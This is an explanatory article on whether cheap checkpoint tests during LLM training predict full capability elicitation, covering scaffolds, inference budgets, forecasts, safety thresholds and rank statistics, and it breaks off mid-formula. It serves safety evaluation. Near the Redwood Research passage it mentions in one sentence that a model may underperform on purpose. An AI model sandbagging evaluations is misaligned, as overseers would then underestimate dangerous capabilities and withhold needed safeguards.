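# How well cheap checks during training predict the results of full capability elicitation

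## Checkpoints, cheap checks and full elicitation

A large language model takes weeks or months to train, and its abilities change throughout. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and test them mostly with cheap checks, which are small, fast tests that need little or no further training. A cheap check measures how a model answers a plain question without help, so it doesn't show what the model could do with fine-tuning for the task, tools, better prompts and many attempts. Full elicitation is a serious effort to find that out, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the two scores. Developers can't run full elicitation on every checkpoint because it is slow and expensive. They need to know how well cheap checks predict its results, and when to stop relying on the prediction and run full elicitation.

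### One model from start to finish

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the checkpoints and training data and reported how long the work took. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that work on the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips (GPUs), which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. The amounts of text below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

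| Stage | What the model trains on | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, academic papers and code | about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of selected text, heavy on math, code and question answering | about 1.5 days, two parallel runs on 512 GPUs each |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | about 1 day on 1,024 GPUs |
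| Supervised fine-tuning | worked examples of good answers | about 2 days, four parallel runs on 256 GPUs each |
| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse answers | about 18 hours of computing, stretched over several days by cluster faults |
| Reinforcement learning | problems on which the model's own answers earn a score | about 5 days, plus 21 days on 224 GPUs for a later release |

During pretraining, a model is trained only to predict the next token. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or act as an agent. To test it, a tester can show it a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one and see how it continues, or measure the probability it assigns to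 a known answer.

The size of each nudge is the learning rate, which developers lower toward the end of training. While the rate is high, the weights keep changing a lot, and a checkpoint saved then usually performs worse than it would if the rate had been lowered first. This is a problem for anyone testing in the middle of a run. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues lowered the rate to zero at regular intervals and tested the result. Doing this for the 32-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so they instead averaged the weights of four checkpoints, each 1,000 training steps apart, and tested the average.

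Developers tend to save their best data for this late phase, which makes early scores harder still to interpret. *How2Everything* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models write out step-by-step procedures, includes scores for a whole series of checkpoints from an older and much smaller Olmo model with 1 billion parameters. The model scored 0.06 at step 20,000 and had climbed only to 1.59 by the end of pretraining, some 1.9 million steps later. After midtraining it scored 6.39. Three quarters of the base model's final score arrived after pretraining proper had ended, and a check on the last day of pretraining would have pointed to a much weaker model. (Post-training then added nothing on this test: the finished model scored 5.96.)

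Post-training covers the last three rows of the table. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces those that scored well. From this stage on, a tester can give the model ordinary requests and expect it to attempt them. Scores can also change a lot. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model gets 43.8% and Olmo 3.1 Think, the later release, gets 96.2%, although the two test set-ups differ.

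Another piece, the scaffold, involves no training. It is a program that lets a model use tools and take many steps on a task. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Much of the research on predicting later ability uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such multi-step tasks built from 500 problems reported in real software projects. The model edits the project's code, and a set of tests checks whether the edit fixed the problem.

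### Cheap checks, from free to costly

Training loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token. It requires no extra computation, since the training program already calculates it. But it combines every skill into one number, so a model can get much better at one rare skill without the loss visibly changing.

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the tester shows the model a question with its options and checks which answer letter gets the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Few-shot benchmarks put a handful of solved examples before the question and usually grade a short written answer, which takes somewhat more compute. Both are less useful early in training. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models often score at the level of random guessing on math, code and multiple-choice questions. While scores stay at that level, a tester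 can't use them to tell a promising checkpoint from a poor one.

Measuring the likelihood of a reference answer gets around this at about the same price. The tester takes an answer already known to be good, feeds it through the model and records how much probability the model gave to each token. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / B

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it, and B is the answer's length in bytes. Suppose the answer is "return total", which is 12 bytes, and the model splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. The first token contributes 1 bit and the second 2 bits, so the score is 3/12, or 0.25 bits per byte. Lower scores are better. If a later checkpoint gives both tokens a probability of 1/2, the score falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. Dividing by bytes makes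 scores comparable between models that split the same text into different tokens.

The measure can improve steadily while the model still gets every answer wrong, so Ettinger and colleagues use it for their small experiments and keep graded benchmarks for larger models. However, it measures likelihood rather than correctness, so two pieces of code that differ by one character can get nearly the same score even if only one of them works. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem with their own likelihood check in *Before They Can Solve*.

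Repeated sampling is a good deal more expensive. The model has to write out whole attempts, and a program has to grade each one. Yu and colleagues, who work mostly at Nvidia, found that the scarce resource in their system was running each project's tests on the attempted fixes, and that the cost per checkpoint of sampling was orders of magnitude above that of measuring likelihood. The standard way to report the result is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it fails all 16 attempts with probability 0.98¹⁶, or about 0.72, so its pass@16 is about 28%. In practice testers make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and work out the chance that k attempts drawn from those n would include a success:

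pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The tester computes this for each task and averages the results.

The 2% calculation gives the wrong result for a whole benchmark because tasks differ in difficulty. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one base model, Qwen3-30B, solved 7.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt. If every task had carried that same chance, eight attempts would have solved 46% of them, but the measured pass@8 was 24%. Success was concentrated on some of the tasks, and the model may have been unable to solve many of the others in any practical number of attempts.

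The cheap check that takes the most compute is a short fine-tuning run. The developer gives each candidate the same brief supervised training, then tests it like a finished model. Qin and colleagues used 70,000 examples for this. Yu and colleagues used 1,000 training steps on 16.8 billion tokens, about a sixth of the text in one of Olmo 3's midtraining runs, so even a "cheap" check can take a lot of compute. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the score partly reflects the fine-tuning data.

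### Why a capable base model can score zero

Running a base model directly in a scaffold can be a poor way to predict how it will perform after post-training. Yu and colleagues tried this with six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved no tasks. After their developers' own post-training, those five solve between 39% and 81%, and they include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the six. Qwen3.5-35B, the only base model to solve any tasks, solved 20% but ranks fourth after post-training.

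Tool calls cause much of the trouble. A scaffold can run a command only if the model writes it in a fixed form, such as JSON, a strict data format with named fields inside braces and quotation marks. A base model has not been specifically trained to use that form. It may leave out a brace, or write the command correctly and then invent the output. Either error can make the attempt fail before the model's knowledge of programming is tested.

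Qin and colleagues, at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured how much format alone matters by giving two base models the same 100 tasks in several formats, without changing the models' weights. Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% of the tasks per attempt with pure JSON, and 33% with ordinary Markdown text for its reasoning and simple XML tags around its commands. For MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 15% and 42%. Some base models therefore do quite well in a scaffold adapted to them, so Yu and colleagues' claim that base models typically score zero on such tasks, however many attempts they get, is too strong. It is unknown whether the five models that scored zero in Yu and colleagues' experiment would also do well in an adapted scaffold, because the only model in both experiments was the one that had already solved some tasks.

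A model can make valid tool calls and still fail most tasks, though. Qin and colleagues also tested checkpoints from their own training run. During the phase with a falling learning rate, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but the model still solved only 10% of tasks at the end of that phase. The share of tasks solved rose to 27% in the next stage, which introduced records of agents at work and much longer texts. A low score from a base model can therefore mean that it lacks the skill or that it can't make valid tool calls, and a developer can't tell which from the score alone.

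### What full elicitation takes

In full elicitation, testers try to get the highest score they can from a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that finding dangerous abilities means testing a model at the upper limit of what it can do, which people can raise after training with better prompts and outside tools. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists methods that include fine-tuning the model on the ability in question, having several agents work together, optimizing the prompts and connecting whatever tools raise performance most. The policy bases the level of effort on the resources of the people who might misuse the model.

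Evaluators spend most of their time running the model on practice tasks, reading the records of what it did, working out why it failed and trying again. Some failures are trivial. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse the task or submit its work unchecked with plenty of budget left. The evaluators fix these problems and rerun the tasks. Other failures look like real limits, and the evaluators have to try more training or better tools without knowing whether either will help. After several rounds, they have tuned everything to the practice tasks, so they use a separate set for the final score.

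Full elicitation also takes a lot of computing. In an ordinary research evaluation, with no special push for the highest score, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) first fine-tuned each model on about 430,000 recorded agent runs. It then ran each model three times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 200 turns per run, so a single score could take up to 300,000 turns. It also ran each model eight times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with a limit of an hour per run, or up to 712 hours of agent time. An elicitation team has to repeat measurements like these for every scaffold and fine-tuned version it wants to compare.

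The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) reports how long assessments take at the large developers that make up this industry body. Automated benchmarks take days. A deeper assessment of a model near a level of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings show a need for outside experts or for trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. The AI Security Institute has since found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured ability, so elicitation can be "full" only within a given budget.

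### The two decisions

A developer with several promising checkpoints has to choose one to post-train without knowing how capable each would become. For this choice, a cheap check only needs to rank the checkpoints correctly. A wrong choice wastes a round of post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3.

Cheap checks also help determine whether a model may have crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind defines the level of ability at which serious misuse becomes possible and ties it to a measurable score on tests of dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers watch "leading indicators" during training, such as benchmark scores or perplexity (training loss on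 another scale), and look more closely when one of them jumps. Developers need to know how close a model is to the threshold, as well as how checkpoints rank, because the best of five checkpoints may be far below it, or all five may be above it. Wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold is also worse than wasting a training run, because the model then goes without safeguards it needs.

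Nearly all the published evidence concerns the choice of checkpoint. Yu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues tested software repair, command-line work and web research, mostly on models with publicly downloadable weights. Neither group measured help with weapons or cyberattacks, so applying their results to the safety decision relies on analogy. The analogy is weakest for the capabilities that are hardest to grade. Automated tests can grade thousands of attempts at a software task, but finding out whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory can require a trial with human participants.

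## How much full elicitation adds to a model's score

To predict the result of full elicitation from a cheap check, a developer has to estimate the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the two scores. The gap varies a lot: most recent measurements fall between almost nothing and about 30 points, depending on the model, the task and what the testers changed. A developer therefore can't reliably measure a 20-point gap on an old model and add 20 points to every later check score. A fixed correction like this could work over a middle range of scores if the gap varied little there, but it would still fail near the top, because a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points.

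### Better scaffolds

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor. It solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Top-scoring scaffolds usually use more computing on each task and include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again.

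An older result from computer security shows a much larger gap. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in one benchmark. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% over several attempts.

Comparisons like these set one team's quick attempt against another team's best work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) instead ran the same five models on the same 139 questions with three different scaffolds, allowing three attempts at each question. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The first scaffold was a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. The second made the model write a plan first,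 and the third split the work into the roles of planner, actor and rater.

On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 6 points apart for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A software fault crashed about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts in the two more structured scaffolds, so its difference was 14 points if the crashes count as wrong answers and 28 if they are left out. The larger figure may be too high if the crashes fell mostly on difficult questions. The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may account for some of the difference between scaffolds.

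With crashes excluded, Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from structure on the harder questions but only 3 points on the easier ones. Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. A developer who estimated Opus's score with structure on the harder questions by adding those 3 points to its score without structure would have guessed far too low.

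A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always raise a model's score. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither seemed to outperform METR's defaults, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Scaffolds could still have made a difference to those models, because the comparison may have been between two well-tuned scaffolds. Starace notes that METR has spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for some earlier models.

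Changing the scaffold can also change which model scores higher. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a small test of three models on 15 retail customer-service tasks in four scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. GPT-4o's score moved by up to 27 points, but that is only four tasks, and each model tried each task once. A much larger study by Ndzomga (2026), which Starace summarizes, covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In that study, the order of models stayed stable, but predictions of their actual scores got worse. The larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that varying gaps harm threshold decisions more than choices between checkpoints.

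### Longer runs and repeated answers

Testers can also let the model work for longer without changing the scaffold. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK's AI Security Institute with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the token budget well above the usual level and let the models submit an answer, think again and submit another. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

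| Benchmark | Usual budget, then raised budget (tokens) | Gain from the raised budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, then 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, then 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million, then 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million, then 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
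| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, then 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap, so adding them would count some gains twice. The gains also vary widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the reported spread was nearly as large as the average gain. The two oldest models stopped improving early on FrontierMath, while most of the newer ones were still improving at larger budgets. The researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems, but if the pattern holds, a developer who measures the gap on last year's model will underestimate it for this year's.

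Some of these gains would be hard to get in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. A person who can't recognize a correct answer would therefore get less from a model than the reported scores suggest. Feedback is more realistic in computer security, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked.

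Security tasks also showed the least sign of scores levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues used earlier runs of ten models on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. They regard their results as a lower bound because they kept the methods simple and didn't tune them to each benchmark.

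### Measuring the gap in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The tester measures the score of a model trained with compute C, first without the technique and then with it. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the technique would reach the higher score. Then:

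compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few problems with the reasoning written out and the model then reasons the same way. Google trained each of its PaLM models on 780 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the 62-billion-parameter model needed 6 × 62 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, and the 540-billion-parameter model needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the smaller model with chain-of-thought prompting beat the larger one without it. The technique therefore helped at least as much as multiplying the training compute by 2.5 × 10²⁴ / 2.9 × 10²³, or roughly 9. This figure is rough because the definition assumes that every model makes the best use of its compute, and models of such different sizes trained on the same amount of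 text can't all do that.

Davidson and colleagues used published results, not new experiments, to estimate how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as each technique. Most techniques matched more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so people who could never afford to train a leading model may well be able to afford to improve one.

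If a technique were always worth the same factor g, a developer could read the elicited score off the curve of simple scores:

elicited score at compute C = simple score at compute g × C

The gap in points would still change during training, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. On a standard logistic curve, the shift that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62% would take another model from 5% to 15%, or from 77% to 92%. A small gap at an early checkpoint, where scores are low, could therefore grow substantially by the end of training.

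The factor also varies by task and model. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped large models more than small ones in the original experiments, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from it in more recent models. The method can't be used when the unaided model fails every task, as many base models do in a scaffold.

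### Two forecasts and what happened

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the best scores that agents would reach with both low and high elicitation. They compared six methods. Two of them predicted a benchmark score directly, one from training compute and one from release date. The other four used compute or release date to predict a general measure of ability and then converted that into a benchmark score. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, is a single number that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. With release date and Elo, the calculation is:

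Elo = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted c, d, e and f to past data. To compare the methods, they fitted each one to the older of 38 models and predicted how the best of the newer models would score on six benchmarks. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

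| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The agent forecasts used the second-best method, based on release date and Elo, because both figures were public for almost all leading models. The low-elicitation forecast was fitted to 17 models in a simple scaffold built for the study, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 were about 55% with low elicitation and 85% with high (54% and 87% in the detailed results).

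In February 2026, the benchmark's maintainers tested current models in an even simpler scaffold with only a command shell. The top ten scored between 70.0% and 76.8%, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), so the low forecast was more than 20 points too low. The best published score that month was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), so the high forecast was a few points too high. The researchers had expected a difference of at least 30 points between low and high elicitation, but it was about 4.

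The most likely reason is that developers had trained their models to do much of what testers used to add from outside. The low forecast assumed no extra computation during the test. By 2026, leading models reasoned at length before acting, and most of the top ten ran on a "high reasoning" setting. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for this development. A simple test in 2026 therefore included some of what counted as elicitation in 2024, so a gap measured in 2024 could not be used to predict the later one.

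Testing conditions still mattered. In the same month, Epoch AI reported on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved "significantly" after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits. Epoch AI's scaffold is also a simple loop.

The benchmark makes the small gap harder to interpret. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found material flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), most often tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all 82 couldn't score above 84%, even with the best elicitation. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in the same kind of simple scaffold, so it must have passed most of the flawed problems. The low forecast had predicted a score of 90% in January 2028.

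For Cybench, a set of security tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a much narrower range, 55% to 66%. They thought this was probably because far less effort had gone into eliciting performance on these tasks. If so, the 11-point gap partly reflects that lack of effort, and a developer who took it as the true gap for security tasks could underestimate how much full elicitation adds.

### When to stop eliciting

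Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a model's score can always be improved further, so elicitation has no clear end. They propose aiming for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computing. It would be safer to put in more effort than any bad actor would, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety researchers' time. They consider the right amount of effort an open question. If a developer stops too early, it may release a model without adequate safeguards, and someone may later discover a technique that makes the model dangerous.

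*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have elicited all of them. Its main example is GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a more limited kind of bound. The developer hires a red team to play the part of attackers and gives them the model. If the red team is more capable than the people who might misuse the model, its best result is an upper bound on what those people could achieve with it. The paper gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. The red team can't match everyone who works on AI in the open, but it can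 use any better method they publish as soon as a terrorist can.

This argument requires only a fair comparison of skill and labor, so it can hold even if nobody can find a model's true maximum. It is much less reassuring about a government with a larger team and secret methods. It also depends on the test tasks being close enough to the real danger for the result to carry over. A model may also underperform on purpose, and its score would then understate what it can do.

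A good bound holds only while the model and the ways of using it stay the same. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and post-training methods improve, which works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers. If someone has stolen the weights, or the developer has published them, a new test may reveal a danger that the developer can no longer contain. The paired results that developers use to calibrate cheap checks also go out of date, because their full-elicitation scores depend on the scaffolds, budgets and fine-tuning used at the time. Predictions fitted to those scores will tend to be too low once better methods are available.

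## Predicting a rank, a score or the crossing of a threshold

A check during training can predict the results of full capability elicitation in three senses. It may rank models in the same order, estimate their later scores to within a stated error, or identify all the models that cross a capability threshold and no others. A check can do well on one of these and badly on another.

In this invented example, a developer has five checkpoints and estimates each one's elicited score by adding 15 points to its score on a quick check during training, because that was the elicitation gap on the developer's previous model. The capability threshold is an elicited score of 50.

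| Checkpoint | Cheap check | Predicted elicited score | Actual elicited score | Crosses 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 38 | no |
| B | 14 | 29 | 52 | yes |
| C | 19 | 34 | 61 | yes |
| D | 25 | 40 | 70 | yes |
| E | 32 | 47 | 78 | yes |

The predicted order is perfect, but the developer expects no checkpoint to reach 50 and four of them do. An alarm set at a cheap-check score of 12 would have flagged all four and not A. But to find that level, the developer would have needed to run full elicitation on some of these checkpoints or on very similar ones.

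### Measures of order

The usual measure of order is Spearman's rho. The tester ranks n models by the cheap check, ranks them again by the later result, and takes the difference d between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rho is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Yu and colleagues report a rho of 0.964 across ten base models for one of their likelihood checks. This means the squared differences in rank add up to 6, since 1 − (6 × 6)/990 = 0.964. Either three separate pairs of neighboring models have swapped places, or one model is two places off and two others are each one place off.

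The pairwise error rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs in which the check favors the model that turns out worse, so guessing gives 50%. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a rho of 0.964 means that two or three of those pairs are in the wrong order. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, which make 1,225 pairs. Some papers instead report Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the pairwise error rate when there are no ties.

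*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) defines its problem entirely as ranking. Whenever the check scores one base model above another, the higher-scoring model should also do better after post-training. The definition doesn't require the check to predict how well either model will do.

### Measures of the score

The simplest measure of error in predicted scores is the average absolute error, which is 24.8 points in the invented example. The predictions in that example are also badly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, checkpoints with a predicted score of 60 would average about 60 after full elicitation. If the developer predicts probabilities instead, good calibration means that about 30% of the checkpoints given a 30% chance of crossing the threshold cross it.

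The same problem arises in medicine when a hospital wants to replace one measuring method with another. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman) describes correlation as misleading for this purpose. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees low correlates perfectly with an accurate one.

Some recent forecasts of benchmark scores have fairly small errors. The method in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of help with the questions and fits a curve to accuracy as a function of help and model scale, so even small models that score near zero without help provide useful data. Its median error in predicting the largest model's unaided accuracy was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard curve fitted to unaided scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts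 later accuracy from a model's earlier scores and losses, with a mean error of 1.99% on 66 tasks. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), the average error was below 3 points for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for the fit. The fit excluded runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing.

However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from two earlier studies and found no predictable relationship in most cases. A relationship that held in one experimental setup could also fail in another. The two 2026 methods address part of this problem, and the neural network also worked on model families absent from its training data. A developer would still have to measure the error on its own models.

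The bigger limitation for safety decisions is that all of these methods predict a later or larger model's score on the same kind of simple test, so their errors don't include the uncertainty about the elicitation gap. Half the forecasts are also further off than the median error, and even a 4-point error matters if the predicted score is 48 and the threshold is 50.

### Measures of an alarm

Two numbers describe how well an alarm works:

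sensitivity = crossings that raised an alarm / all crossings

specificity = non-crossings that raised no alarm / all non-crossings

In the invented example, the developer's predictions have a sensitivity of 0 out of 4 and a specificity of 1 out of 1. Lowering the alarm level catches more crossings and usually causes more false alarms. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) reports this trade-off for a system that flags machine-written exam questions likely to be rejected. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 raised sensitivity to 0.90 and cut specificity to 0.42. Moving a cutoff doesn't change the order of the scores, so rho would stay the same.

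The error rates also depended on the subject. At the cutoff of 0.25, specificity was 0.56 for math questions and 0.31 for English. A developer who tunes an alarm level on coding tasks therefore can't assume it will have the same error rates on biology tasks.

Sensitivity is hard to measure in practice. A developer that runs full elicitation only after an alarm never finds out about the crossings the check missed. To measure sensitivity, it also has to run full elicitation on some checkpoints that raised no alarm.

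A safety margin makes the task easier, because the check has to identify models that are well below the threshold rather than locate the exact point of crossing. According to Shah and colleagues, developers currently set this margin in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. They then look for a test result showing that the model is at least that far below the threshold.

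### Why the range of models matters

A correlation depends on which models are in the sample as well as on the check. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, show the effect of the sample with a group of people whose body mass index and waist measurement had a correlation of 0.82. When they split the group into four bands by body mass index, the correlation was lower in every band. The relationship between the two measurements was the same, but people within a band differed less in body mass index, so it could account for less of the variation in their waists.

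The base models that Li and colleagues tested ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and on one benchmark their check had a correlation of 0.91 with scores after post-training. Two checkpoints from the same run differ far less, so the check will probably do worse at choosing between them. Zeng and colleagues measured this effect in models of the same size. Their better predictors were right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs that ended up furthest apart after fine-tuning, but did little better than chance for the fifth that ended up closest together.

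Comparisons between benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found that two benchmarks often rank a wide range of models similarly but rank the best few differently.

Noise is part of the reason. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model varied by 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, so a one-point difference between two of them may mean nothing. They divided the spread of scores between models by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of one model. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models' scores put training datasets in the same order as larger models' scores did. Neither the spread nor the fluctuation alone predicted this agreement well.

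Developers can improve the ratio by averaging the scores of several neighboring checkpoints or by increasing the differences between models. The hints in *Hinted Scaling Laws* increase these differences, and they helped testers rank nearly indistinguishable models from only a few samples.

Restricted range can also make a good check look bad. If a developer fully elicits only the checkpoints that score high on the check, it will see a weaker correlation between check scores and elicitation results than it would across all its checkpoints. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes the same mistake in student admissions, where people judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the students who got in. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this a "time-honoured fallacy". The exam may have correctly screened out the weakest applicants, but they are missing from the data.

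### Many models or one run

Most published correlations are calculated across finished or nearly finished models from different developers. A developer in the middle of training needs to know whether they hold across checkpoints of one model, and there is much less evidence on that. Zeng and colleagues, for example, left intermediate checkpoints to future research.

*No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model, is one of the few sources. It compares checkpoints' benchmark scores before and after a short fine-tuning run. For ten checkpoints late in training, the correlation between the two sets of scores (rho) was 0.438. The scores before fine-tuning differed by at most 1.2 points, and 14 of the 44 untied pairs were in the opposite order after fine-tuning.

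The number of training steps did much better. Ranking the same ten checkpoints by age gives a rho of 0.96 with their scores after fine-tuning, so a developer could have ignored the benchmarks and preferred the later checkpoint. A high correlation within a run may therefore be weak evidence that a check is useful. Bland and Altman mention that shoe size can correlate with spelling ability among schoolchildren, because both increase with age. Likewise, almost any two scores that rise during training will correlate. A check during training is useful within a run only if it adds information beyond the step count, for example by identifying a checkpoint that is worse than its age suggests.

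Comparisons between developers have a different weakness, because a company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too. That would raise the correlation across companies without helping anyone choose between two checkpoints of the same model.

### What ten models can establish

Rho is an estimate, and another ten models would give a different value. To get an approximate 95% interval, statisticians often use the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1 so that the errors are roughly symmetrical:

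z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

standard error of z = √(1.06 / (n − 3))

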